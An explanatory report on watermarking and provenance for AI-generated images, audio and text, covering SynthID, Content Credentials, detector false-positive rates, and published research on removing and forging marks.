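Watermarks are hard to hide in pictures with little detail, such as nearly uniform images, logos in a few flat colours and sparse drawings. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of these pictures unmarked, because making the mark weak enough to be invisible on them would make it less robust on all other pictures. A fake invoice, which is mostly blank paper, may therefore be harder to mark than a fake photograph.

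### Sound and video

Audio watermarks go into the waveform, the rapid rise and fall of air pressure that a recording stores. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), SynthID changes the strength of the sound's frequencies by amounts too small to hear and doesn't rely on a label in the file.

Google DeepMind (2024) built its video watermark on the methods for images and sound. It marks every frame, so even a short clip contains marked frames. The soundtrack has its own mark. Rijo notes that Google's checker can therefore find a watermark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds of a video and none in the pictures. This would help expose a real video of a politician to which someone had added a few seconds of cloned speech, provided that the cloning tool added a mark.

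A recording's length also reduces the delay that marking causes. Gowal and colleagues explain that an encoder can mark the start of a recording while the model is still producing the rest, but it can't mark a picture until the image model has finished it, which keeps the user waiting.

Google's and OpenAI's public tools check files that someone uploads, so they could not warn a parent during the fake kidnapping call.

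### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes OpenAI, Google and Meta. When an image generator that follows the standard makes a picture, its software also makes a signed record, the *manifest*, in four steps:

1. *Write the claims.* The software lists facts about the picture's origin, such as which product made it, when, and that the product used AI.
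2. *Bind them to the picture.* It computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the picture's data, and adds it to the claims. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. *Sign them.* The provider uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a digital signature from the claims. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
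4. *Add a certificate.* The certificate is a statement from a recognised authority that the public key belongs to, say, OpenAI. The software stores it in the file with the claims and the signature.

A program that displays Content Credentials checks that the certificate comes from an authority on its trusted list, uses the public key to check the signature, and recomputes the picture's hash to see whether it matches the recorded one.

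These checks catch most attempts to falsify a record. If a forger changes "made with AI" to "taken with a camera", the signature no longer matches the claims. If the forger copies a genuine photograph's manifest to a fake, the hash in the manifest does not match the fake image. A forger who writes new claims and signs them with their own key has no trusted certificate for that key.

Deleting the manifest is much easier. It leaves an ordinary file with no sign that a record ever existed, and since most pictures online have never had one, a missing record arouses no suspicion. Even a record that passes every check shows only who signed the claims and that the picture hasn't changed since, so viewers still have to trust the signer that the claims were true.

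An honest edit also changes the hash, so editing software that supports the standard writes a new manifest. If a newspaper's picture editor crops a photograph, the software records the crop, computes a hash of the cropped picture, signs the new claims and keeps the old manifest as part of the history. A reader can then see where the photograph came from and what the newspaper did to it. Software that doesn't support the standard usually drops the manifest or keeps one that no longer matches the picture.

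A screenshot copies the colours on the screen into a new file, which has no record of the original image's origin. As a partial remedy, the standard lets a watermark in the picture point to a copy of the manifest in an online database. This works only if the watermark survives and somebody maintains the database.

### Cameras that sign real photographs

The same kind of record can be evidence that a photograph is real. A camera that supports Content Credentials writes and signs the manifest when the user takes the picture, before anyone can alter it. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* describes the Pixel 10 as the first smartphone to do this for photographs in its built-in camera app. In May 2026, Google announced that Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones would soon sign videos too, and that Instagram would label photographs and videos from Pixel phones as camera-captured.

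Signing genuine photos in the camera doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who make fakes. A watermark on AI images helps only if the forger's tool adds one, and an attacker can choose a tool that doesn't. Obtaining a signature from a camera's private key would be much harder. A signed original can also help a photographer or crime victim show that a picture is genuine when somebody dismisses it as AI-made.

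A camera's signature doesn't prove that a photograph shows a real scene. Someone can photograph a fake displayed on a good screen, and the camera will correctly record that it took the picture. Few cameras sign their photographs so far, so a missing signature is no reason to think that a photograph is fake.

### One image, step by step

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a realistic picture of a flooded railway station and wants people to believe it is real. The picture goes through four stages before it reaches them.

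*Generation.* The file leaves ChatGPT with both signals, a SynthID watermark in the pixels and a manifest signed by OpenAI.

If a user crops a picture in a basic photo app that doesn't support Content Credentials, the manifest will be missing or invalid. The watermark probably survives a light crop, but a heavy one can destroy it. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reports a Reuters test of Content Seal, Meta's image watermark. Meta's detector recognised all 40 original pictures but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. With only 40 pictures, the true figure could be quite different, but Meta accepts that heavy cropping may remove the signal. SynthID-O did far better in Google's own tests, where the detector found 99.97% of marks after the most severe crops, rotations and similar edits. Reuters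 and Google used different pictures and crops, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much better SynthID is.

A screenshot removes any remaining trace of the manifest, but the watermark can survive because the new file contains nearly the same colours. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed that spread on Reddit and X in the summer of 2026. People had taken screenshots of it and reposted them, but the fact-checking site Snopes still found a SynthID watermark. This case doesn't show how often screenshots defeat the watermark, since a fake that had lost its watermark would not have made the same headline.

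When the user uploads the picture, the social network resizes and compresses it. The watermark will usually survive this too, although the damage from each edit accumulates. The manifest is already gone, but many platforms would have removed it at this stage even if the user had uploaded the original file.

A viewer who checks the final picture can therefore learn that it came from an OpenAI tool, but not when it was made or what has happened to it since, because those details were in the manifest. The example also assumes that the misuser edits the picture for convenience and doesn't try to remove the mark.

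### OpenAI's adoption and Google's public detector

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface, and on 31 July it extended SynthID to supported audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company uses both because each has weaknesses. Content Credentials can carry detailed context but get lost in uploads, format changes and screenshots, while the watermark is more durable but holds less information.

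People checking a picture for a SynthID mark once had to guess which company had made it. The check in Google's Gemini app recognised only Google's marks, and OpenAI's website recognised only OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. One check of an image, video or audio file covers marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google says Apple will follow soon. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), the detector also shows which segments of a video or audio file carry a mark.

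*Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google has used SynthID to mark more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio since 2023. In May the totals were 100 billion and 60,000 years, which implies that Google marked well over 500 million images and videos a day between then and the report. People make just over a million checks a day through Google's Search, Gemini and Chrome, or about one for every 500 to 600 new items. That count excludes any automatic scanning by social networks, but it suggests that suspicious viewers check very few of the marked pictures.

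Limited coverage is a more serious problem for catching misuse. Meta marks its pictures with Content Seal and has its own checker, so Google's detector would find no match for a fake from Meta's image model. Images from open-weight models usually carry no SynthID mark. In May, Google named ElevenLabs, which sells realistic synthetic voices, as one of the companies adopting SynthID, but the public detector covered four companies when it opened in October, and ElevenLabs was not one of them. Someone who uploaded a recording of a suspicious call could not rely on the detector to recognise an ElevenLabs voice.

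## What a detector's answer proves

Suppose a bank's customers receive a letter asking them to confirm their passwords on a website, and Anthropic's detector finds Claude's watermark in it. The watermark is evidence that Claude was involved in producing the text, but not that Claude wrote it or that a particular person used Claude to commit fraud.

### Involvement, authorship and misuse

The bank may have written a genuine letter and asked Claude to translate it. The fraudster may then have copied the translation and replaced the web address. The mark would still be there, although the fraudster never used Claude. Anthropic warns on its support page that people often give Claude their own text to proofread, translate or summarise, and that someone else may later change the marked text or mix it with other material. In its article on the watermark, Anthropic says the mark "cannot distinguish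 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'"

*Claude Leaves a Mark*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, warns that a brief drafted entirely by Claude may carry the same type of signature as one that a lawyer wrote and sent to Claude for help with the grammar. Like the warning to press officers, this applies much more to translations and thorough rewrites than to light corrections. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says a watermark could become evidence in disputes over authorship. It would be weak evidence, because the US Copyright Office asks applicants to describe what the human author contributed, and a watermark doesn't measure that.

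The mark also doesn't identify a user. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, likewise tells readers not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from the result of an OpenAI detector. An OpenAI help page adds that a signal doesn't reveal why someone created the content. A realistic picture of a flooded railway station, for example, may have started as material for an emergency drill. To connect a fake to a person, investigators need other evidence, such as the provider's account records.

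A watermark could in principle identify users. The simplest design would give each user a separate key, but the detector would then have to try every key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 180 million people a month. If each test had a 1% false positive rate, an unmarked text would falsely match about 1.8 million users. The paper describes a faster scheme, whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, since 28 bits are enough to tell 180 million people apart. Even this scheme would identify only an account, and the account's owner might be the bank employee who ordered the translation.

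### When the detector finds nothing

A letter with no detectable mark may still have come from Claude. It may be too short for the mark to be detected, or someone may have paraphrased it. Six older Claude models may also not mark their text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly they pick words.

The letter may also come from another company's model, since Anthropic's key works only for Claude's watermark. Suppose people wrote 600 of 1,000 letters, Claude wrote 100 with a watermark, and other models wrote 300. A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of Claude's letters and 9 of the other 900. Of the 901 letters it doesn't flag, 307 come from an AI model. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a letter is AI-written only slightly, from 40% to 34%.

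For pictures, a negative result proves even less about authenticity. Someone can alter a photograph by hand, or present a genuine picture of an old flood as news. Neither involves an AI model, so there is no mark to find.

The wording of a result can also mislead. OpenAI's checking service for developers reports separately on an image's Content Credentials and its SynthID watermark, and an image may have one without the other. If the credentials come from another company, the service returns "not detected", even when they record that an AI model made the picture. A developer has to check a separate field to see who issued them.

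### An average over keys that nobody uses

A positive result can't support even the claim of involvement unless the detector rarely flags unmarked text. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors keep to the false positive rates their designers promise. They ran seven text detectors on 12 collections of unmarked text and three image detectors on eight collections of unmarked images. Most collections had 10,000 items. For each detector, they drew 1,000 random keys, set the target false positive rate at 1%, and measured the share of each collection that each key falsely flagged.

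The text schemes were the green list, Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text with two detectors, textGrain, Meta's TextSeal and GaussMark. GaussMark hides its signal by adding small random numbers to a model's weights. The image schemes were Tree-Ring, VideoSeal and Stable Signature. VideoSeal uses a trained encoder, while Stable Signature builds the mark into the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels.

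For most of these schemes, the guaranteed false positive rate is an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. Suppose the detector never flags unmarked text with 90% of keys and flags a tenth of it with the other 10%. The average is then 1%, as guaranteed, but a provider that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of unmarked texts for as long as it used that key.

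The tests showed a milder version of this problem. With the green list, keys flagged an average of 0.9% of texts or less in every collection. But between 6% and 15% of keys, depending on the collection, flagged more than 1.5% of texts. Dao and colleagues call these keys bad. In samples of 10,000 texts, fewer than 1 key in 1,000 would exceed 1.5% by chance alone. GaussMark's keys flagged almost exactly 1% of texts on average, but in one collection 17% of them were bad.

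Common phrases cause much of the trouble. The green list depends on the previous token, which is very often "the". A key that happens to make many common nouns green after "the" raises the count of green tokens in almost every English text. Counting each repeated pair of tokens only once within a text doesn't help, because the same pairs recur in other texts.

textGrain and SynthID-Text compute their seeds from four preceding tokens, and few sequences of four tokens recur often. No textGrain key was bad on ordinary web pages. On Python code 4.4% were, because programmers copy the same licence notices and templates into many files. Dao and colleagues confirmed the explanation by changing a simplified green-list scheme to use four preceding tokens. On web pages, the share of bad keys fell from 11.8% to zero, and on code it fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. The drawback is that a longer context makes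 the watermark easier to remove, since changing one word also changes the seeds for the next four tokens.

### Calibration on the wrong kind of text

A provider can try to avoid a bad key by *calibrating* its detector. Engineers run the detector with the actual key on a sample of unmarked texts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those texts exceed. SynthID-Text's more sensitive detector needs this step because it learns from examples how to weigh the keyed scores in a text, and no formula predicts the total for an unmarked text.

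Calibration works if the texts people later check resemble the sample. Dao and colleagues calibrated this detector separately for each key on 10,000 passages from web pages, again with a target of 1%, and then tried it on other kinds of unmarked writing.

| Unmarked text | Average false positive rate | Share of keys above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 0% |
| Other web pages | 1.1% | 0% |
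| US patents | 1.3% | 13% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 95% |
| Technical chat logs | 7.7% | 100% |
| Company emails | 10.7% | 100% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% | 100% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 100% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 100% |

With the worst keys, the detector flagged more than 40% of the unmarked Python files. This is a particular problem for code, which carries little watermark signal. Even if the detector caught every marked script, a flag would less than triple the odds that a script is marked.

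The watermark itself doesn't cause the problem. SynthID-Text also has a simpler detector that averages the scores and takes its threshold from a formula. Its average false positive rate was close to 1% in every collection, and at most about 5% of its keys were bad. Both detectors look for the same mark, so a provider could switch to the simpler one without marking its texts again, but it would lose some sensitivity. In tests on marked passages of 1,000 tokens, the simpler detector found 97.8% and the other found all of them.

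Calibration also goes out of date. When Dao and colleagues calibrated detectors on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from later years, SynthID-Text's learned detector deteriorated fastest. Changing the type of image caused similar problems. Calibrating Tree-Ring on everyday photographs increased the share of bad keys on chest X-rays from 4% to 40%.

The tests by Dao and colleagues show that a 1% error rate measured on web pages can be far off for other text, and that outsiders can't tell whether a provider has dealt with the problem. They did not measure error rates for Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so the researchers rebuilt it from the company's technical report. They infer from Google's 2024 paper that Google uses the learned detector, but cannot confirm it. Google may well calibrate on code and legal writing too, and Anthropic uses its own version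 of the method. The tests also left out SynthID-Image, so they don't apply to Google's public detector for pictures.

Programs such as Pangram and GPTZero, which look for typical AI phrasing and need no key, have a similar weakness. Dao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such programs were much more likely to flag an essay if English wasn't the author's first language. OpenAI took down its own program of this kind in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. A watermark test should be fairer, since it looks for a secret pattern rather than a style, but calibrating it on a narrow sample brings back some of that unfairness.

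### The price of a stricter threshold

For schemes with a formula, Dao and colleagues propose requiring much stronger evidence before flagging a text. Suppose a provider wants at most a 0.5% chance of drawing a key whose false positive rate exceeds 0.5%. If more than 0.5% of keys had rates above 0.5%, the average over all keys would be above 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. Setting the threshold so that the average is at most 0.0025% therefore rules this out. The chance of either drawing a bad key or drawing a good one that wrongly flags a given text is then at most 1%. This works whichever texts people check, as long as the formula holds for them.

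At this threshold, no key of any scheme had a false positive rate above 1.5% in the tests. The table shows the share of watermarked 1,000-token passages that the text detectors still found.

| Scheme | Found at the 1% threshold | Found at the 0.0025% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain (rebuilt) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Green list | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.6% | 95.3% |
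| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| GaussMark | 99.4% | 89.4% |

The schemes ran on different language models, which explains part of the gap between their results. When Dao and colleagues used the same model for all of them, the stricter threshold caused few extra missed detections for any scheme at this length.

A thousand tokens is about 750 words, though, and watermarks are harder to detect in shorter texts. If half the vocabulary is green and a passage is 60% green, it must be about 136 tokens long to pass a 1% threshold and about 410 to pass the stricter one. A provider that adopted the stricter threshold would accuse fewer innocent people but miss more phishing emails.

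The proposal can't work for SynthID-Text's learned detector, which has no formula. Calibrating it to a false-positive rate of 0.0025% would take at least 40,000 sample passages per key, and those passages would have to resemble the texts people check. Dao and colleagues recommend against using calibrated detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm.

### How many flags are right

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends partly on how many of the texts carry a mark, so a false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of flags are correct.

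Suppose someone checks 10,000 texts, of which 500 are marked, with a detector whose true positive rate is 90%. It flags 450 of the marked texts. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 unmarked texts, so 83% of its 545 flags are right. If the false positive rate is 40%, the detector wrongly flags 3,800 texts, and only 11% of its flags are right.

Odds give the same result. Before the check, the odds that a text is marked are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies them by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. With rates of 90% and 1%, the factor is 90, which gives odds of 90 to 19. If the false positive rate is 40% instead, the factor is only 2.25.

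Marked texts may also be much rarer. If only 50 of the 10,000 are marked, 69% of flags are wrong even at a 1% false positive rate. An investigator who already has good reason to suspect a particular letter can therefore trust a flag more than a platform that scans every message can.

Whoever runs a detector has to choose an acceptable false positive rate, as BLOPIG's technical blog post *Claude now watermarks its text* explains. A social network that adds a small label to flagged posts might accept 1%, but a school probably shouldn't. If 30 students each hand in ten essays written without AI, a 1% rate produces about three false flags. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the same text and key give the same result every time. Any further check has to use other evidence, such as the student's drafts.

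### Who may run a detector

If providers let everyone use their detectors, students accused of using AI could check their own essays, and customers could check suspicious letters. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, points out that people who want to remove a watermark could keep editing a text or picture until the detector no longer finds one.

The EFF also objects to secret detectors. Anyone who wanted to check a private message would have to send it to the company that runs the detector, and social networks would have to submit every post they wanted to label. If several providers each used their own key, a recipient who didn't know which model to suspect would have to send the message to all of them. The EFF wrote before today's large text watermarks existed, but both objections apply to them.

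Content Credentials largely avoid the dilemma because anyone can check them with the public key. Anthropic's free tool *Check if a file was made with Claude* runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. The tool can't check text. Text watermarking schemes use the same secret key to embed and detect the mark, so publishing the key would also help people forge the mark.

Google's public detector for images, video and audio has daily limits, and, as Rijo reports, its terms ban bulk checking by software. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a digital fingerprint of each one for 24 hours. The daily limits and the ban slow down someone who wants to test hundreds of slightly different copies, although a patient attacker could spread the work over several accounts. They also prevent a newsroom from using the site to screen thousands of pictures.

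Anyone can check an image or a short audio clip on OpenAI's website, and developers can do so through a programming interface with strict rate limits. But OpenAI limits text checks to approved researchers and expert organisations. According to Rijo, this is because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", rather than the risk that attackers will test their edits. The caution is sensible, but the restriction means that few outsiders can measure the errors, which is why Dao and colleagues had to rebuild the detector. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source software, which would let researchers test the method, though not the company's own key.

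Anthropic restricts text checks too, but its list of eligible users is broader. It includes regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Some businesses that must verify marks on their own Claude output can also apply. Anthropic says it plans to widen access. The broader list makes this detector more useful for investigating misuse than one open only to researchers, because the police could check the bank letter.

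The bank's customers could not test for Claude's mark themselves, and Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people have no way to do so. This matters most when a result counts against someone. A university may qualify for access to the detector while the student it accuses does not. To challenge a flag properly, the student would need not only access but also the score, the threshold and how often the detector wrongly flags similar writing with the key in use.

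## Removing and forging marks

Unlike the user who cropped the picture of the flooded railway station, an attacker may be trying to remove the watermark. They can search for the change that damages the mark most and the picture least. Other attackers forge a provider's mark on content that the provider's model didn't produce.

### Surviving accidents and surviving attackers

*What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance* (Fernandez, 2026) and *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) both distinguish robustness from security. *Robustness* means that a mark survives ordinary processing, such as compression, filtering or cropping. *Security* means that people without permission can't remove, read or write the hidden message. Images are compressed and resized on a mass scale for reasons unrelated to the marks, whereas an attacker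 knows that a mark is there and often knows how the scheme works.

A mark can be robust to ordinary edits without being secure against deliberate attacks. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) tested Tree-Ring and a later variant, RingID, which both hide rings in a picture's starting noise. Detection remained fairly reliable when the researchers rotated pictures by 75 degrees, blurred, cropped or compressed them, or added noise. After the most successful of the attacks designed to remove such marks, the detector found none of the Tree-Ring marks and 1% of the RingID marks, at a false positive rate of 1%.

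Part of the reason is geometric. The starting noise of these pictures consists of 16,384 numbers. If a detector computes a weighted sum of them, a random change typically moves the sum only 1/128 as far as a change of the same size chosen to have the most effect on it, because 128 is the square root of 16,384. Compression isn't purely random, but it isn't designed to remove the mark, so a high detection rate after compression is weak evidence that the mark will survive an attack.

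### Altered text that keeps its mark

Some forgery takes no skill. The bank's letter still carried Claude's mark after the fraudster changed the web address in it. If a water company used Claude to write a notice saying that the tap water is safe to drink, a prankster could insert the word "not" without removing the mark.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found that no method of marking text resists both removal and forgery. Watermarks survive moderate editing, so people can change what a marked text says without removing the mark. Nobody can forge a signed record such as Content Credentials without the provider's private key, but copying the text out of its file removes the record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes AI watermarks as "functionally opposite to digital signatures",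 because a watermark should survive changes to the document, while a signature should break.

Using both a watermark and a signed record helps only partly. If the water company publishes its notice as a signed PDF, anyone with that file can check what the notice originally said. But the prankster can paste the text into an email, which drops the record, and then add the "not". The email then has a watermark but no record, just like honest text copied out of a document.

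A provider could also log everything its model writes and search the log for passages that resemble a suspicious text. Puccetti rates logging as the method in the study most resistant to editing. The stored copy would also show that the original notice contained no "not". However, Puccetti says that keeping all users' output would prevent people from exercising their right to deletion under EU data protection law.

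A more skilled forger can learn the watermark from a large number of marked texts and then write new ones that appear to carry it. Puccetti judges that this takes considerable expertise and may only partly succeed. A language model trained on another model's marked output may also start to produce the mark by accident. If a company trained its own model on Claude's answers, that model could in principle produce text that Anthropic's detector attributes to Claude.

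### How editing weakens a text watermark

Editing a watermarked text damages the watermark at more positions than the ones edited. SynthID-Text and textGrain compute each token's seed from the four preceding tokens, so replacing one token spoils the evidence at up to five positions, its own and the next four.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate how much of the signal is left if an editor who doesn't know the key replaces tokens at random. If the editor replaces a share *d* of the tokens and each seed depends on *h* preceding tokens, a position keeps its signal only if all *h* + 1 tokens stay the same. The surviving share is

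ρ = (1 − d)^(h + 1)

A detector that simply adds up the scores then needs a text 1/ρ² times as long to reach the same confidence. With *h* = 4, the formulas give:

| Tokens replaced | Positions that keep the signal | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 33% | 9 times |
| 27.5% | 20% | 25 times |
| 40% | 8% | 165 times |

With a green-list watermark, a passage in which 60% of the tokens are green needs 400 tokens to reach a z-score of 4. If only a fifth of the positions keep their signal, the excess over 50% shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, and the z-score of the same passage falls to 0.8. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the length, reaching 4 then takes 25 times as many tokens, which is 10,000 tokens or roughly 7,500 words.

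The detector can't identify the spoiled positions, so it counts their noise as well. If it could ignore them, five times the length would be enough. Delbianco and colleagues warn that a provider that overlooks this noise will overstate how much editing its watermark can withstand. In their simulation with 4,000 scored tokens, counting only the surviving positions suggested that the mark could withstand the replacement of 36% of tokens, but the true limit was 20%.

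The formula assumes the replacements are scattered. Forty scattered replacements in a 400-token text spoil about 164 positions, while replacing one block of 40 tokens spoils only 44. This is why paraphrasing can do less damage than expected. Puccetti cites a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer's group, which found that paraphrases often leave stretches of the original long enough to carry the mark.

Still, light editing can hide the mark in a short text. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a simple, one-round version of Google's tournament and replaced 10% of the tokens. At 200 tokens, their detector confirmed the mark in 24% of marked texts and gave an uncertain result for roughly two thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the mark in 90%. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires companies that sign it to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so many of the texts they must mark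 may be too short to identify after a few edits. Google's full tournament has more rounds and a stronger signal per token, so the simulated rates don't apply directly to Gemini. But OpenAI's figures for textGrain also show a steep fall. Rijo reported that detection dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

A detector that can only return yes or no will also mislead people about edited text. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated theirs on unedited text so that it would wrongly rule out the watermark in 10% of marked texts. When they replaced 15% of the tokens, it wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of marked texts. They recommend that detectors return "inconclusive" for any text outside the conditions that the provider tested.

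Better statistics can recover some of this loss, but for textGrain, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved a limit. As texts grow longer, no test can reliably tell marked text from unmarked text unless the share of positions that keep the mark shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. At 10,000 tokens, 1/√*n* is 1%. The limit is stricter for predictable text, where Gumbel-max tolerates more editing.

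In textGrain's standard form, with a fixed number of columns in its table, the simple summed test detects everything that any test could, given enough text. But it needs more text than the best test if a constant share of the marks survives, because its rate of missed marks falls more slowly with length. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe another test that achieves the best possible rate even when the share of edited text is unknown. They also show that using more columns for longer texts could bring textGrain up to Gumbel-max's limit, but the summed test would miss the extra signal.

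### Watermarks in the sand

These limits describe editors who change words without aiming at the mark. A more general argument, "Watermarks in the Sand", concerns people who want to remove it. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, a summary by three of the people who developed the argument, conclude that strong watermarking is impossible under natural assumptions. The argument has two premises:

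1. *The attacker can judge quality.* Given a changed version of a text or picture, the attacker can tell whether it is still a good response to the original request.
2. *The attacker can make small changes that preserve quality.* Enough of these changes must also be able to lead from one good response to almost any other.

If both conditions hold, a long series of small changes eventually gives the attacker a nearly random choice from all the good responses. Most of these can't carry the mark, because a detector that flagged them would also flag a lot of unmarked content. Suppose a letter has 100 places where either of two wordings would do. That makes 2^100 good versions, about 1 followed by 30 zeros. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags only about one in 100 of them, so a version picked at random will almost certainly pass as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or any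 knowledge of the scheme.

The logic is hard to fault, so whether the argument holds in practice depends on how well real attackers satisfy its premises. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested this on text, using three watermarking schemes, including the green list, and found removal much less certain than the theory suggests.

The first premise held only roughly, since even language models specially trained to judge quality misclassified 20% of edits. These errors accumulate. If half of all proposed edits are harmful, and the judge approves 80% of the harmless ones and 20% of the harmful ones, then one in five approved edits is harmful. After 50 approved edits, a text would contain about ten harmful ones.

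The second premise was also weaker in practice. The edits moved the text away from its starting point slowly, so the attacker needed more of them, which raised the cost and gave the judge more chances to make a mistake.

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested a version of the attack for pictures, which repeatedly redraws small patches. It removed the watermark from all 150 test pictures. An automatic judge checked that the quality didn't fall, but only 64 of the results stayed within the researchers' limit for visible difference from the original. These changes matter little to someone who needs any convincing picture of a flooded station, but more to someone who needs a particular face or document to stay exactly as it was.

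Both premises will probably become easier to satisfy. Edelman and colleagues predicted this in 2023, reasoning that better models are also better at judging and editing. *Sandcastles in the Storm* accepts that cheap reasoning models could make the judging accurate enough for the attack to work. Its 20% error rate comes from models now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence that the attack would fail today.

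The argument means that no provider can promise a watermark that survives every quality-preserving attack, though Delbianco and colleagues point out that this doesn't make watermarks useless. Francati, Goonatilake and colleagues (2025) used coding theory to prove a sharp limit on how much corruption of the hidden signal any cryptographic watermark can withstand.

There is little evidence about how well people outside laboratories can remove or forge marks. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that a program advertised as removing a newly announced text watermark collected more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. The stars show that many people were interested in removing watermarks, but nobody had published any evidence that the program worked. Most people who tried it would have had no way to check, because the big providers restrict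 access to their text detectors.

### Forging an image mark from one picture

Attacks on image marks have been more successful than attacks on text marks. Zhu and colleagues tested eight schemes, including their own, ISTS, that mark a picture while an image model generates it. The attackers didn't have the key, the image model's weights or the details of the scheme, but they could use another image model to plan their changes.

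The researchers tried to make each scheme's detector miss marked pictures (removal) and accept unmarked pictures as marked (forgery). The table shows each detector's results against the most successful attack of each type, at a false positive rate of 1%. Before any attack, every detector found all the marks.

| Scheme | Marks still found after removal | Forgeries accepted as marked |
|---|---|---|
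| Tree-Ring | 0% | 73% |
| Shallow Diffuse | 0% | 55% |
| Gaussian Shading | 0% | 100% |
| ROBIN | 0% | 95% |
| RingID | 1% | 100% |
| ZoDiac | 0% | 100% |
| SEAL | 0% | 48% |
| ISTS | 18% | 37% |

Forgers needed only one marked picture to achieve the forgery rates in the table, and any marked picture that a user posts online will do. They can then put the mark on a genuine photograph. Someone who wanted to discredit a real picture of a flooded station, for example, could cause a detector to identify it as AI-generated.

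Each test used only 100 pairs of pictures, and all of them came from a version of Stable Diffusion. The study didn't cover SynthID or Meta's Content Seal, which may do better or worse. Fernandez considers marks that companies add to finished pictures less secure against deliberate removal than marks planted during generation. If that is right, the commercial schemes have no obvious advantage. Google's detection rate of over 98% after severe edits doesn't show how well its mark resists deliberate removal, because those edits weren't attacks on the mark.

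An attacker may also change what a picture shows, for example by replacing a train in a station with a boat. Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Understanding Semantic Perturbations on In-Processing Generative Image Watermarks*, note that researchers have studied such edits much less than compression or rotation. Bistroń and Piotrowski expect attacks that redraw a picture with a generative model to keep getting stronger. Compression can do only limited damage, but redrawing improves as image models improve, with no extra effort from the attacker.

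### Defences that hide the pattern

The attacks in these tests rely on most schemes planting the same kind of pattern in the same place every time. ISTS instead chooses where to put the pattern, and when to add it during generation, based on what the picture shows. A pattern copied from a picture of a cat is therefore likely to be in the wrong place for a picture of a station.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the detector in ISTS so that it checks for both the original pattern and its reverse. Some removal attacks push the hidden signal so far that it reverses. A normal detector misses the reversed pattern, even though it is evidence of a mark. Checking for both substantially raised ISTS's score against the strongest removal attack.

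Even so, ISTS missed 82% of the marks after that attack, and Zhu and colleagues call its worst-case results unsatisfactory. They also assume that attackers don't know how the defence works, but its design and code are public, so a provider that used ISTS would have to expect attacks tailored to it.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) relies on secret keys instead of a secret design. An earlier defence of this kind scrambled the starting noise with one secret transformation, so that attackers couldn't tell which direction would damage the mark. It was provably secure against people who could only look at marked pictures. Lee and Chang showed that someone who can also submit a batch of pictures to the detector can work out the transformation. Because the provider uses the same transformation for every picture,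 this exposes all of them.

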